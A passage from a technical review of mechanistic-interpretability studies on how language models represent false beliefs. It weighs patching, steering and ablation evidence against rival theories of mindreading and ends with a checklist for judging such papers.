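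These results are also the best of 176 that Aoki and Kawahara obtained for each model by combining 16 layers with 11 values of $\alpha$. They selected the best combination on the same stories they used to measure its effect. Some combinations had the opposite effect, with net rates as low as −0.10 in Llama and −0.12 in Qwen. The Qwen result is a little more convincing than this selection suggests, since four neighbouring values of $\alpha$ at layer 75 all gave net rates between 0.15 and 0.20. But at the best $\alpha$, the effect was gone or slightly reversed five layers earlier and five layers later.

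The map $W$ is also poorly constrained by the data. Each vector in these models has 8,192 numbers, so $W$ has about 67 million entries, but it was fitted to fewer than 160 pairs of stories. With so few pairs, $W$ can only return a weighted sum of the "you" vectors from the training stories when it is given a new story. A low net flip rate might therefore reflect a poor map and be weak evidence about simulation. Aoki and Kawahara partly acknowledge this when they point out that the relevant structure may not be linear.

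### Why an explicit-belief model predicts the same flips

Suppose instead that the network follows the explicit-belief model, where $B$ is what the person in the question believes. $B$ is "oat" in Noor's story and in the "you" story without the swap, and "almond" in the "you" story with the swap. Across the training stories, a regression would learn to match the value of $B$ in one vector with its value in the other. Editing Noor's vector so that its image resembles $y^*$ would then change her $B$ from "oat" to "almond" and flip the answer.

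With a perfect map the explicit-belief model predicts a net flip rate of 1, exactly as simulation does. So the result excludes neither.

It doesn't exclude the simpler rival explanations either. In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a closely related model with the same number of layers, the lookback study found that the vector at the last token holds the answer after layer 56. If Llama-3.1 is similar, an edit at layer 75 probably changes which milk the model is about to name. Averaging over the order of the options removes the letter but not the milk. Under every rival explanation, including an access rule with no belief variable, the model must have determined which milk to name by that layer.

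The training stories make this reading more likely. The map was trained only on stories in which the character had missed the change, so it had no examples to learn how a network represents that a character knows about the change. The stories were about many different things, though, so the map could learn how "oat" in one vector corresponds to "oat" in another.

A simple control would be to replace "you" with a second barista, Priya. She fills a pitcher with oat milk, the story does not mention the swap, and the question is what Priya believes. If a map from Noor's vectors to Priya's produces as many flips as the original map, then the original result did not depend on the first person. The control matters because a chat model may treat "you are working as a barista" as a story about another character, in which case the "you" vectors don't represent the model's own view.

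Even so, a simulationist could accept equal flips for Priya, since the network might simulate her as well. Separating the two accounts requires a damage test like the one for Yvonne's inference. The researcher would disable the attention heads that the model needs to infer from the coworker's swap that the pitcher now contains almond milk, then ask what Noor believes in a version of the story where she watched the swap. If the model simulates Noor, it should make the same mistake about her belief, whereas a model that represents beliefs explicitly and has separate machinery for updating them should still answer correctly.

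### Beliefs, photographs and Python lists

Sahin and colleagues tested whether the machinery Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct uses for false beliefs is specific to beliefs. Their study comes closest of those here to a full interchange test, because they state two variables in advance (whether a representation has diverged from the world, and what the answer is) and predict an answer for each swap.

In one of the three belief stories, Alice passes a taco truck on Elm Avenue, and Bob later drives it to Juniper Lane. Alice either sees the move or doesn't. In the photograph version, someone takes a picture of the truck before or after the move. The third version is a short Python program. If `b = a.copy()` and an element of `a` then changes, `b` keeps the old element, much as Alice keeps her old belief when she doesn't see the move. If `b = a`, both names refer to the same list, so `b` changes too.

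To separate the variables, they built three kinds of pair. With Alice as the example and one of the two patching directions:

| What differs between the runs | Original run | Counterfactual run | Answer if the head carries divergence | Answer if the head carries the place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence only | sees truck go from Elm to Juniper (Juniper) | misses truck going from Juniper to Elm (Juniper) | Elm | Juniper |
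| Answer only | sees truck go from Elm to Juniper (Juniper) | sees truck go from Juniper to Elm (Elm) | Juniper | Elm |
| Both | sees truck go from Elm to Juniper (Juniper) | misses truck going from Elm to Juniper (Elm) | Elm | Elm |

The first row is especially useful because both runs end in "Juniper", so a head that carried the answer from one run to the other would change nothing. Only a head that carries the fact that Alice's information is out of date should push the model towards "Elm".

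They patched one head at a time at the last token of the prompt and measured the shift towards the predicted answer in logits. Logits are the scores that a network gives to possible next tokens before it turns them into probabilities. For each type of story and pair, this gives one effect per head, averaged over templates and both patching directions.

The heads that respond to divergence lie mostly in layers 29 to 35 of 48, and those that respond to a change of answer in layers 36 to 46. In the belief stories, the two sets shared only five heads, and the two lists of effects correlated at 0.21. When both divergence and answer changed, a head's effect was close to the sum of its effects when each changed alone (a correlation of 0.98, against 0.81 for the divergence effect alone and 0.72 for the answer effect alone). The heads' layers alone don't explain this fit. When negative effects were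 counted as zero, the correlation was 0.97, and it never rose above 0.45 in 5,000 random shuffles of the heads within their layers.

Because each patch changes only one head, the sum shows that a head has the same effect whether or not the other variable also changes, but not what happens when both groups are patched together.

For divergence, the heads' effects for beliefs correlated at 0.76 with their effects for photographs and at 0.87 with their effects for code (Python lists). The effects for photographs and code correlated at 0.85. A correlation of 0.76 leaves about 42% of the variation between heads unshared ($1 - 0.76^2$), and some of that could be specific to beliefs. But the effects for beliefs were more similar to those for code than to those for photographs, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the unshared part mainly reflects a difference between minds and everything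 else.

### Steering beliefs with photographs

Similar lists of heads don't prove that the heads send the same signal. Sahin and colleagues had proposed patching head outputs from one domain into another as the stronger test, but their reported transfer experiment uses steering. For each of 22 divergence heads chosen from the belief stories, they computed the average difference between its outputs on diverged and non-diverged prompts, separately for beliefs, photographs and code. They then added the resulting directions to prompts from each domain, scaled to the size of the target domain's own difference.

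The shifts below are relative to random directions of the same length. For photograph and code prompts, the table gives the effect as a share of what the domain's own direction achieved:

| Prompts | Belief direction | Photograph direction | Code direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 20.9 logits | 23.2 logits | 15.6 logits |
| Photograph | 68% | 100% | 23% |
| Code | 36% | 39% | 100% |

Directions computed from photograph prompts steer the model's answers on belief prompts slightly better than directions computed from belief prompts, even though the belief directions were tested on the same prompts used to compute them, which gave them an advantage. When the same directions were applied to the wrong heads, the shift stayed within one logit of zero. So the effect depends on giving each head its own direction, and at least part of that direction carries over from photographs to beliefs.

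Transfer is much weaker in the rest of the table. A code direction achieves less than a quarter of the home effect on photographs, and a direction from either kind of story achieves less than 40% on code. The selection of heads may explain some of this, because all 22 come from the belief task and photographs or code may depend more on other heads. Even so, a shared component plus something particular to each domain fits these numbers better than one shared signal does.

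A shift of 20 logits also may not change many of the model's answers. In a separate experiment on belief stories, the same researchers steered the residual stream just after layer 41. They took the average difference in activations between false- and true-belief stories and subtracted it from the activations for false-belief stories. This shifted the balance by 13.5 logits towards the truck's real location, but only 5.3% of the model's answers named that location. Accuracy was 94.2%, about the same as with a random direction (94.7%). Adding the difference to true-belief stories had a larger effect, cutting accuracy from 92.9% to 64.4%, compared with 85.8% for a random direction. For the experiment with the 22 heads, they report only the shift in logits, so it isn't clear how often the model's answer changed.

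The residual-stream experiment tested how the signal works. After each edit, the later retrieval heads attended more to the location that the edit favoured and less to the one they had favoured before, as expected if the signal directs their attention. To test whether this change in attention affected the answer, the researchers left the steering on but restored these heads' query vectors, which help determine where the heads attend, to their normal values. This undid 21% of the shift in the answer on false-belief stories and 58% on true-belief stories, compared with 5% and 7% when they restored other heads in the same layers. Redirected attention therefore explains part of the shift, but on false-belief stories most of it happened some other way.

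### What the divergence signal rules out

The pairs that differ only in divergence show fairly clearly that these heads carry something that selects between places, not the place Alice has in mind. For belief stories, the remaining candidates for what they carry are the belief pointer, access, divergence, and the inhibition signal in Leslie's model, all of which predict "Elm".

In another template, Alice dyes her brunette hair violet, and the question is what colour her friend Jennifer would say it is. In the true-belief version, Jennifer never sees the new colour, but Alice phones to tell her about it. A rule that counts only what Jennifer has seen gives "brunette", and so does the registration model. A network that followed either would fail every story of this type, which make up a third of the true-belief stories, so its accuracy on true-belief stories couldn't be above 67%. Qwen scored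 92.9% before any steering. This rules out both accounts for Qwen, at least in their strict forms, but it doesn't rule out an access rule that also counts hearing.

These heads respond to photographs and to code such as `a.copy()`, which a mechanism dedicated to psychology would not be expected to do. If Leslie's claim is that the machinery for selecting a false belief handles only minds, the heads are evidence against it in Qwen2.5-14B. They are also evidence against the suspicion that the model has merely memorized the plot of the Sally-Anne story, unless the memorized template is abstract enough to fit a Python program.

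In the stories, the outdated location always comes first, so the heads might track the position of the answer rather than divergence. To test this, the researchers wrote pairs of programs in which the answer is at the same token position whether the list is a copy or an alias. Patching the heads still had about 90% to 99% of its usual effect.

Another control weakens the case that the signal checks the particular fact being asked about. The researchers copied a list, changed only its first element, and asked about the second, which was still the same in the copy and the original. The outputs of the divergence heads tracked whether the list as a whole was a separate copy. Once the researchers accounted for that, whether the queried element had changed made no significant difference. The signal may therefore indicate that a record is separate, rather than that it is outdated, though token position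 also correlated with the outputs, so the result isn't conclusive. In a story about Sally, these two interpretations would differ if she missed a change to something else in the room and the question was about her unmoved marble.

These experiments leave open what the models compute before the last token. The models have to work out that Alice was out of sight, that the photographer came too early, or that `.copy()` makes a new list. These can't all be the same computation, and all the patches come after those computations. Sahin and colleagues say that their findings leave open "additional belief-specific computations" and don't establish whether the models also mentalize. They add that with only two candidate places, a pointer is hard to distinguish from a bias in where the retrieval heads attend. Gemma-2-27B-it showed the same split between earlier divergence heads and later answer heads,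 and the same additivity (0.99), but the residual-stream steering was done only in Qwen.

Finding a signal like this is not evidence for or against simulation, because a model that simulates and a model that applies a theory could both use it to retrieve the answer. The pretend input, if there is one, would have to come earlier in the computation.

### Switching parts off

Two further studies look for such machinery by disabling parts of the model. Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, asked whether language models use the same internal units for mindreading and for pragmatics (working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as with irony or hints). Using a method borrowed from brain imaging, they compared each unit's activation on stories that require mindreading with its activation on matched stories that don't. One of their four sets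 of stories contrasts false beliefs and unfulfilled wishes with outdated photographs, descriptions of people, descriptions of objects, and mechanical causes. They then set the most selective units (at most 1% of the total) to zero and retested the model. As a control, they zeroed the same number of the least selective units.

Across 20 models and all the sets of stories, zeroing the mindreading units lowered performance on mindreading tasks, with an estimated effect of 0.25 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.35). But this effect was only 0.06 larger than that of zeroing the control units (0.02 to 0.11). The results for pragmatics were similar, with an effect of 0.30 that was 0.07 larger than the control effect. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that most of the drop in performance came from zeroing that many units of any kind, and a small part from zeroing these particular units.

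The last prediction was that pragmatic ability would decline more than general language ability, measured with tests of grammar and of whether one sentence follows from another. The estimate was in the predicted direction, but its interval included zero (0.17, from −0.07 to 0.41). Only two of the four story sets, the one with false beliefs and one about economic games, produced the larger effect relative to the control units.

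The most telling result, reported in the appendix, comes from 13 of the models that were also tested on entity tracking, where the model reads what is in each of several boxes and has to say what a given box contains. Zeroing the units found with the false-belief or economic-game stories hurt entity tracking at least as much as it hurt mindreading, while the effect on analogies was smaller or less consistent. So units selected because they respond more to minds than to photographs also matter for tracking what boxes contain. This counts against treating them as a module for psychology, and it fits the suspicion that belief questions rely heavily on ordinary binding.

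Ablation can't tell us much more than this. It sets values to zero instead of taking them from another story, so no theory of mindreading predicts a specific answer afterwards. Theory-theory, simulation and general tracking all predict only that something will get worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues describe their method as coarse and name activation patching as one more precise option.

Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, report what looks like a sharper dissociation. Mechanist is an AI system that proposes hypotheses about how models work and runs the experiments itself, here with agents based on Claude Opus 4.7. One case study uses prompts such as "James believes the 2026 World Cup final is held in Los Angeles." The prompt then continues with either "In reality, the final is held in", where the correct answer is New Jersey, or "James thinks the final is held in", where it is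 Los Angeles. The paper labels the first case "personal belief", meaning the model's own, although the task is only to state a fact.

The system ranked attention heads by how sensitive each kind of answer was to their weights, and then set the top ones to zero. These are the results for Pythia-1B, a small open model:

| | Correct on what James thinks | Correct on the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Before zeroing | 86% | 78% |
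| One head in layer 4 set to zero | 34% | 71% |
| Three heads in layers 7, 9 and 12 set to zero | 100% | 21% |

Zeroing random heads changed little, and the model could still predict general text almost as well. The system found similar heads in OLMo and Qwen2.5 models, though in the larger models the facts depended on many more heads. Wang and colleagues conclude that models develop separable heads for their own beliefs and for beliefs they attribute to others.

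The percentages suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't involve James's mind. The early head may help the model copy from the prompt, while the three later heads may help it retain facts from training. In both failures, accuracy is well below the 50% that guessing between two answers would give. Without the three later heads, the model answers "Los Angeles" to nearly every question, repeating the place it has just read. Without the early head, it tends to answer with the place it remembers from training.

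The location of the early heads supports this. In two of the Qwen2.5 models, the head for attributed beliefs is in the first layer, where attention has access only to the individual words and their order. The head therefore can't hold the result of working out who believes what, though it could help prepare the copying.

The prompts state James's belief outright, so completing them doesn't require inferring it. Replacing James with a leaflet would be a good control. If completing "The leaflet gives the location as" depends on the same early head, that head isn't specific to beliefs. Separate heads also don't imply separate stores for what is real and what James thinks. On very similar prompts, Steele and colleagues found one shared place for the value and a separate signal for which value to fetch.

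The system also amplified the heads instead of turning them off, using a small classifier to choose which group to amplify for each question. Accuracy rose by 15.3 percentage points in Pythia-410M, 8.8 in Pythia-1B and 3.5 in Pythia-2.8B, much more than from adding a hint to the prompt. The largest gain was in Pythia-410M, the only model for which the paper reports "no clean localization". Amplification can evidently help even when nobody has found a clean set of belief heads, so the gains are weak support for the theory behind it.

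### Beliefs about beliefs

Simulation theory is more distinctive in how it explains nested beliefs. To answer "Where does Amy think Ben thinks the cake is?", a simulator would imagine being Amy, and then, as Amy, imagine being Ben. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines what models do with questions like this, after showing that most existing questions don't require any nesting.

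If Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watch the cake's last move together, then "Where does Amy think Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is?" has the same answer as "Where is the cake?" For each step of such a question (what Amy thinks, what Amy thinks Ben thinks, and so on), the researchers find the latest event that determines the answer. The number of different events is the question's effective order. In Hi-ToM, a well-known benchmark, only 2.5% of the questions with four levels have an effective order of four.

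They wrote 1,000 questions in which every level depends on a different event. When four recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, had to answer directly, they averaged 73.5% on questions with one level and 20.0% on questions with four. With reasoning turned on, they averaged 60.5% on questions with four levels. Twenty people who read three of the stories and couldn't look back at them answered 6.7% of the four-level questions correctly.

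For the internal analysis they used Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, answering directly. They stopped the question and answer tokens from attending to one paragraph of the story at a time and measured the drop in the log-probability of the model's answer. For correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the deciding record, the event that settles the whole question, lowered the log-probability by 16.7 nats in Gemma and 12.1 in Qwen3. (Nats are units of natural logarithm, so a drop of 12.1 makes the answer about 180,000 times less likely.) Hiding a paragraph that settles only an earlier step lowered it by 0.5 nats in Gemma and 0.2 in Qwen3.

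Many wrong answers would have been correct for a question about a shorter chain of people, such as what Amy herself thinks. In 81% of these cases in Gemma and 90% in Qwen3, the answer depended most on the paragraph that settles the shorter question, and hiding the paragraph that settles the original question made almost no difference.

Nested simulation predicts this pattern just as well as a direct search for one event does, so the result doesn't show that the models skip the nesting. It does count against a procedure in which the model first works out where Amy thinks the cake is and then uses this to work out where she thinks Ben thinks it is, because that procedure would need the earlier paragraphs. In the simulation model, the pretend input for Amy is the list of events she saw, and the pretend input for Ben as Amy sees him is the part of that list that she knows Ben saw too. The answer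 comes from the last event on the shorter list. Suppose Amy and Ben watch the cake go into the fridge, and Amy alone then watches it go into the oven. The oven event determines what Amy thinks, but it isn't on the shorter list, so hiding the paragraph that describes it should not change the answer "fridge".

You and colleagues also patched activations between questions that differ in one name. Information about that name moved directly from it to the last token, with little sign of passing through the other people in the chain. This was an interchange of activations, but they used it to trace a route and had no causal model of nesting whose variables they could swap. They note that intermediate nested representations remain possible. Testing for these would take two stories with the same events and different witnesses. If the network marks each event by whether Amy knows that Ben saw it,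 then copying the marks from a story in which she and Ben watched the oven together should change the answer about what Amy thinks Ben believes from "fridge" to "oven", without changing the answer about what Ben himself believes.

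## Deciding whether a match supports the theory

Suppose a researcher runs the test for nested beliefs by copying the marks for what Amy knows from one story into another, and the network gives the predicted answer after 95% of the swaps. This result supports the theory only if a network that worked differently would probably have scored lower. A high IIA can have several other causes, and a researcher can check for most of them.

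### Alignment maps that supply the answer

The second equality circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows the problem on a small scale. Its output copies $D_2$, which holds the whole answer, and nothing depends on $D_1$, which records whether the first pair matches. Aligning $D_1$ with $B_1$ gave an IIA of only 50%. But a less direct alignment keeps $B_1$ as $D_1$ and sets $B_2$ to 1 if $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal and 0 if they differ.

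For the same original input (0, 0, 0, 1), $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, so $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$. To change $B_1$ to 0 and keep $B_2$ at 0, the researcher has to set $D_1$ to 0 and $D_2$ to 1. The output becomes 1, as the first circuit predicts. This works for every pair of inputs, so the IIA rises to 100%. The circuit itself hasn't changed and still doesn't use $D_1$. The new alignment succeeds because it overwrites $D_2$, which is the answer.

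Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is nearly always possible. If researchers may use any reversible alignment map, then every network implements every algorithm that gives the same answers as the network. The proof needs five assumptions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts.
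2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues show that this almost certainly holds for transformers with random weights, if one ignores rounding.
3. At every layer, for each possible answer, some setting of the activations would make the network give it.
4. The network is large enough to give each variable of the algorithm its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit per layer to spare.
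5. The network solves the task.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Because the inputs are countable, only countably many activation vectors occur at a given layer, whereas a single coordinate can take uncountably many values. The vectors can therefore be relabeled so that each coordinate alone identifies the whole vector, and with it the whole input story. The belief can then be worked out from whichever coordinate the researcher calls "belief."

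Suppose the researcher swaps that coordinate from John's story into Sally's. One coordinate now identifies John's story and the others identify Sally's. No real story produces this combination, so the map can translate it back into any activations not already assigned to another combination. By the third assumption, some activations make the network answer "shelf" and others make it answer "box", so the map can use whichever kind produces the answer the theory predicts. Theory-theory, simulation, the selection processor and the access rule could therefore all score 100% on the same network.

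Constructing a map like this requires complete knowledge of the network and of every story, so Sutter and colleagues tested whether ordinary training could find one in practice. They first used a small three-layer network on a version of the equality task. The IIA for the two-step algorithm fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, the kind that distributed alignment search learns, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear maps. They then tried untrained networks with random weights, and the most complex map still reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs.

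Their second task was to complete sentences in which, for example, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, so the next word should be "Juana". The high-level variable was the order in which the names appear. On Pythia language models with random weights, non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% at all sizes from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models never learn this task, and the maps did better on their untrained versions than on their trained ones. The maps must therefore have supplied an ability that the networks lacked. The theorem doesn't cover these networks because they don't meet the fifth assumption.

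Linear maps gave more plausible results. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000 of training, and the IIA for linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy, while an eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA from the start. But the IIA for linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so they may also have learned some of the task.

One control is to repeat the search on a network with the same architecture but random weights. If the IIA is as high there, the trained network's score doesn't support the theory. This control matters less for whole-vector patches, such as those that produced "beer" and "tea" in the lookback study, because they don't require training a map.

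### Which maps to allow

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and connect it to an older debate. Hilary Putnam, in 1988, and John Searle, in 1992, argued that simple definitions of implementation make it trivial for a physical system to implement a computation. David Chalmers and others replied that the system's parts must also have the right causal relations. The new theorem is stronger because it shows that implementation can be trivial even with that requirement.

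They answer that a network implements an algorithm only relative to a class of permitted maps. They are inclined to accept the unrestricted class as a minimal notion of implementation, since the map gives a researcher control over the network's output. But they don't think every true claim of implementation is a good explanation. We usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in cases we haven't tried, or after further training.

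Suppose a child solves the equality task with shapes and faces, and we explain this by saying that she has a variable for whether the second pair matches. She should then also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. If she can't, the variable was about faces at most. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a language model's behavior on unfamiliar versions of a task, such as one with a price in Turkish lira.

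For stories about Sally, the map should be trained on one set of stories and then work, without retraining, on stories with other names, objects and plots. A map that has only memorized the right outputs would have none memorized for these new stories. Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence for this, because their non-linear map failed when the test sentences contained names that were absent from training. The map had done well on new sentences with familiar names, so testing only on held-out stories from the same template is too weak.

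The two groups still disagree on several points. Geiger and colleagues write that the complicated maps "could not even be learned", but this fits only one of the three equality algorithms that Sutter and colleagues tried. For that algorithm, which copies the first input, IIA stayed near 50%, probably because the map was too small. The groups also disagree about a study that found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues count this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues count it as linear with more than one dimension and say that nobody has yet found a non-linear causal variable in a pretrained language model.

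No one has a principled argument for linear maps. Sutter and colleagues lean towards them because the scores track learning, but admit they can't formally justify this intuition. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restriction to vary with the system and the task. For now, a researcher can at least choose the class of maps before looking at any scores, and use the same class for every rival theory.

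### More than one model can fit

Restricting the maps still doesn't guarantee a unique answer. According to Sutter and colleagues, Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with the same network, and that one algorithm can align with different parts of it. Sun and Toneva think this makes it hard to verify that an interpretation is complete and faithful (*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, 2026).

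Two models can both fit a network without conflicting. The explicit-belief model with a pointer and the lookback model can do so because the lookback model describes the same process in more detail. But if two models disagree about the intermediate steps and fit equally well, as the access rule and the divergence signal do on the one-move story, a high score for either supports both. Telling them apart requires a pair of inputs for which the two models predict different outputs, such as a pair with a phone call.

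Sun and Toneva propose a way to compare two networks without naming the algorithm either one uses. They make many variants of each network by altering parts that don't matter for the task. Then they check whether the variants of one network resemble each other more than they resemble the other network. If the two sets are indistinguishable, the score, called congruity, is close to 1, and the networks probably work in the same way.

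The method was tested on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The networks followed six hand-written procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting, with 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks that followed the same procedure. It averaged 0.43 among the sorting networks and 0.01 between sorting and counting networks. The method could help show whether a finding about Llama on false-belief stories also holds for Qwen. It wouldn't show which theory of mindreading describes them, and because it measures resemblance by linear transformations, it also assumes that linear structure is what matters.

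### Dormant pathways

A linear map can also mislead by activating a part of the network that is normally inactive. Suppose a network stores whether the agent saw the move in a signal $w$, which is 1 if she did and −1 if she didn't. Elsewhere it has two units, $u$ and $v$. Unit $u$ is 1 if she saw the move and 0 if she didn't, but no later part of the network uses it. Unit $v$ could affect the answer but is 0 on every story. The network outputs the new place if $w + 4v$ is above zero and the old place otherwise.

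A researcher searches for the access variable only in $u$ and $v$ and finds the diagonal direction halfway between them. In the original story the agent misses the move, so $(u, v)$ is (0, 0). In the counterfactual story she sees it, so $(u, v)$ is (1, 0). Putting the counterfactual's diagonal part into the original run gives (0.5, 0.5). Now $w + 4v$ is $-1 + 2 = 1$, and the network names the new place, as the access rule predicts. The reverse swap gives (0.5, −0.5), and the network names the old place, again as predicted. The IIA is 100%, although neither unit influences the answer in ordinary runs.

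Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues raised this problem in 2023 and called such results interpretability illusions. According to Sutter and colleagues, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that the illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps and depend on what one means by a cause. One could say that the diagonal direction controls the answer in the invented network, but a theory of mindreading is about how the network reaches its answers when nobody interferes, and the 100% is misleading about that.

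Later work has not solved the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* found that checking whether the patched vectors look natural doesn't help. Removing the direction isn't a safe check either. If the agent saw the move, removing the diagonal part turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), and the network gives the wrong answer. The removal experiment by Steele and colleagues on answers about belief is therefore less conclusive than it looks.

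A better check is to swap the whole vector at the same location. In the example, this replaces (0, 0) with (1, 0), $v$ stays at 0, and the answer doesn't change. If swapping part of a vector changes the answer but swapping the whole vector doesn't, either the part works through a dormant pathway or something else in the vector cancels its effect, and the researcher should find out which. In the lookback study, swapping the chosen directions worked about as well as swapping the whole vector on the tea and beer predictions, which is reassuring.

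### Averages that hide two strategies

An IIA of 60% might mean that the theory is roughly right for all stories, or exactly right for some and wrong for the rest. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, describe a way to distinguish these cases. They keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly and find a candidate alignment. Then they draw a graph in which a line joins two inputs if swaps between them succeed in both directions. A group of inputs with at least 98% of the possible lines between them forms a "bucket" that the theory explains well. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

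They tried it on a version of GPT-2 that they had trained to evaluate the formula "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$". An early location seemed to hold the answer, with an IIA of about 78%. The buckets showed that the swaps worked as long as "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was false, in which case the answer is $o_3$. So the location held only part of the computation. Repeating the procedure recovered the remaining steps and showed that the network didn't use the equivalent formula "($o_1$ or $o_3$) and ($o_2$ or $o_3$)".

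Li and colleagues tested whether Gemma-2-2B-Instruct finds the answer by position in lists of ten groups, each with a person, a container and a drink. Swaps worked in both directions for only 24% of pairs. The successful bucket contained mostly questions about the first three groups and the last one, which matches what Gur-Arieh and colleagues had found by hand. A classifier using the model's internal features picked out new inputs with an IIA of 98%.

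The same could happen with false-belief stories. Suppose a network uses a belief pointer in 60 of 100 stories, but recognizes the Sally-Anne plot in the other 40 and gives its well-known answer. The pointer location matters only in the 60, so a swap that should change the answer works only if both stories come from that group. If both groups have the same mix of agents who saw and missed the move, the IIA on such swaps is $0.6 \times 0.6$, or 36%. The theory would seem to have failed, even though it is right for most of the stories. The buckets would reveal the 60, and a classifier might show that the other 40 all have, for example, a character who leaves the room and comes back.

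However, a bucket can also score well when the part of the vector being tested does nothing. In another experiment, Li and colleagues examined a part of Llama-3.1-8B's vectors that was supposed to hold the language of a city. Its IIA was only 14.3% overall but about 98% among English-speaking cities and among Spanish-speaking ones. Swapping the language of one English-speaking city for that of another should change nothing, so a part of the vector that did nothing would score just as well. Similarly, stories in which every agent missed the move could form a perfect bucket for a location that does nothing. A bucket counts as evidence only if it contains enough swaps that should change the answer.

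### How many swaps are enough

Patches after layer 56 in the lookback study produced "tea" in all 80 pairs. A network that matched the prediction only 95.5% of the time would still have a 2.5% chance of matching all 80, since $0.955^{80} \approx 0.025$. The 95% confidence interval for the match rate therefore starts at about 95.5%. That lower bound is quite good, but it is much lower with fewer pairs. If only five of the pairs discriminate between two theories, matching all five gives an interval that starts at 48%.

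Reporting the best of many layers also weakens the result. If a researcher tries all 80 layers of a model, the simplest correction divides the permitted 5% error among them, and the confidence interval for 80 matches in 80 swaps then starts at about 90%. A researcher who tests the chosen layer on fresh pairs doesn't need this correction.

The calculation also assumes that the researcher decided on 80 swaps in advance. If she checks the score as she goes and stops when it looks good, the interval is too optimistic. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) adapts a statistical method that allows for this. To test the claim that the network fails on 10% of swaps, the researcher can imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on matches, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. If the claim is true, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 dollars,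 however long the game goes on. So if the gambler reaches 20 dollars, the researcher can reject the claim and stop.

The method limits the size of the bets, so when the gambler bets against a failure rate of 10%, each match can multiply the money by at most 1.05. Multiplying it by 20 takes at least 62 matches in a row, since $1.05^{62}$ is just over 20. In Asiaee's experiments it took 64, because the first bets are smaller. Ruling out a failure rate of 5% took 125. A researcher who watched the score throughout and saw 80 matches in 80 swaps could therefore claim an IIA of at least 90%, but not of at least 95%.

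These figures apply only to the kinds of story and swap the researcher sampled. Asiaee compared a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a smaller version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. The two agreed on 99% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and on 69% when the chance was 50%. Similarly, a researcher who tests 80 pairs from four story templates could learn a lot about those templates but very little about a fifth.

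### Claims wider than the evidence

Even a sound result can turn into an exaggerated sentence in the abstract. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims by Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question. The lowest is about what goes together, the next about what happens if someone intervenes, and the highest about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence from one level doesn't establish a claim on a higher one. Applied to mindreading, this gives distinctions like these:

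| Evidence | What it supports | What it doesn't yet support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads off whether Sally saw the move | The information is present | The network uses it |
| Swaps at a location change the answer as the pointer model predicts | The location can control the answer in this way | This is *the* mechanism for beliefs |
| Removing what the location holds makes answers about Sally wrong | The removal disrupts the network | What it removed was a representation of belief |
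| Swaps succeed on stories about restaurants | The model fits stories like these | The network reasons about minds in this way in general |

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This result depended heavily on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

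The second row of the table is the most relevant to this method. A successful patch shows that changing a location is sufficient to change the answer. It doesn't show that the location is necessary, or that it is the only one where a change would have this effect. Joshi and colleagues recommend testing in both directions, by restoring the right activations in a run that gives the wrong answer and disrupting them in a run that gives the right one. Researchers still have to decide what to replace the removed activations with, and another part of the network may compensate for their removal.

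### A checklist for judging a paper

1. Did the researchers write down the rival theories as causal models, and do they give a score for each?
2. On how many pairs do the rivals predict different answers, and what are the scores on those pairs alone?
3. What IIA does the same search reach on a network with random weights?
4. Does the alignment map work, without retraining, on stories with new names, objects and plots?
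5. Did the researchers fix the class of maps before they saw the scores, and use the same class for every rival?
6. Do they report the failures, including the locations they tried without success, the kinds of story where the swaps didn't work, and the stories they left out because the network answered them wrongly?
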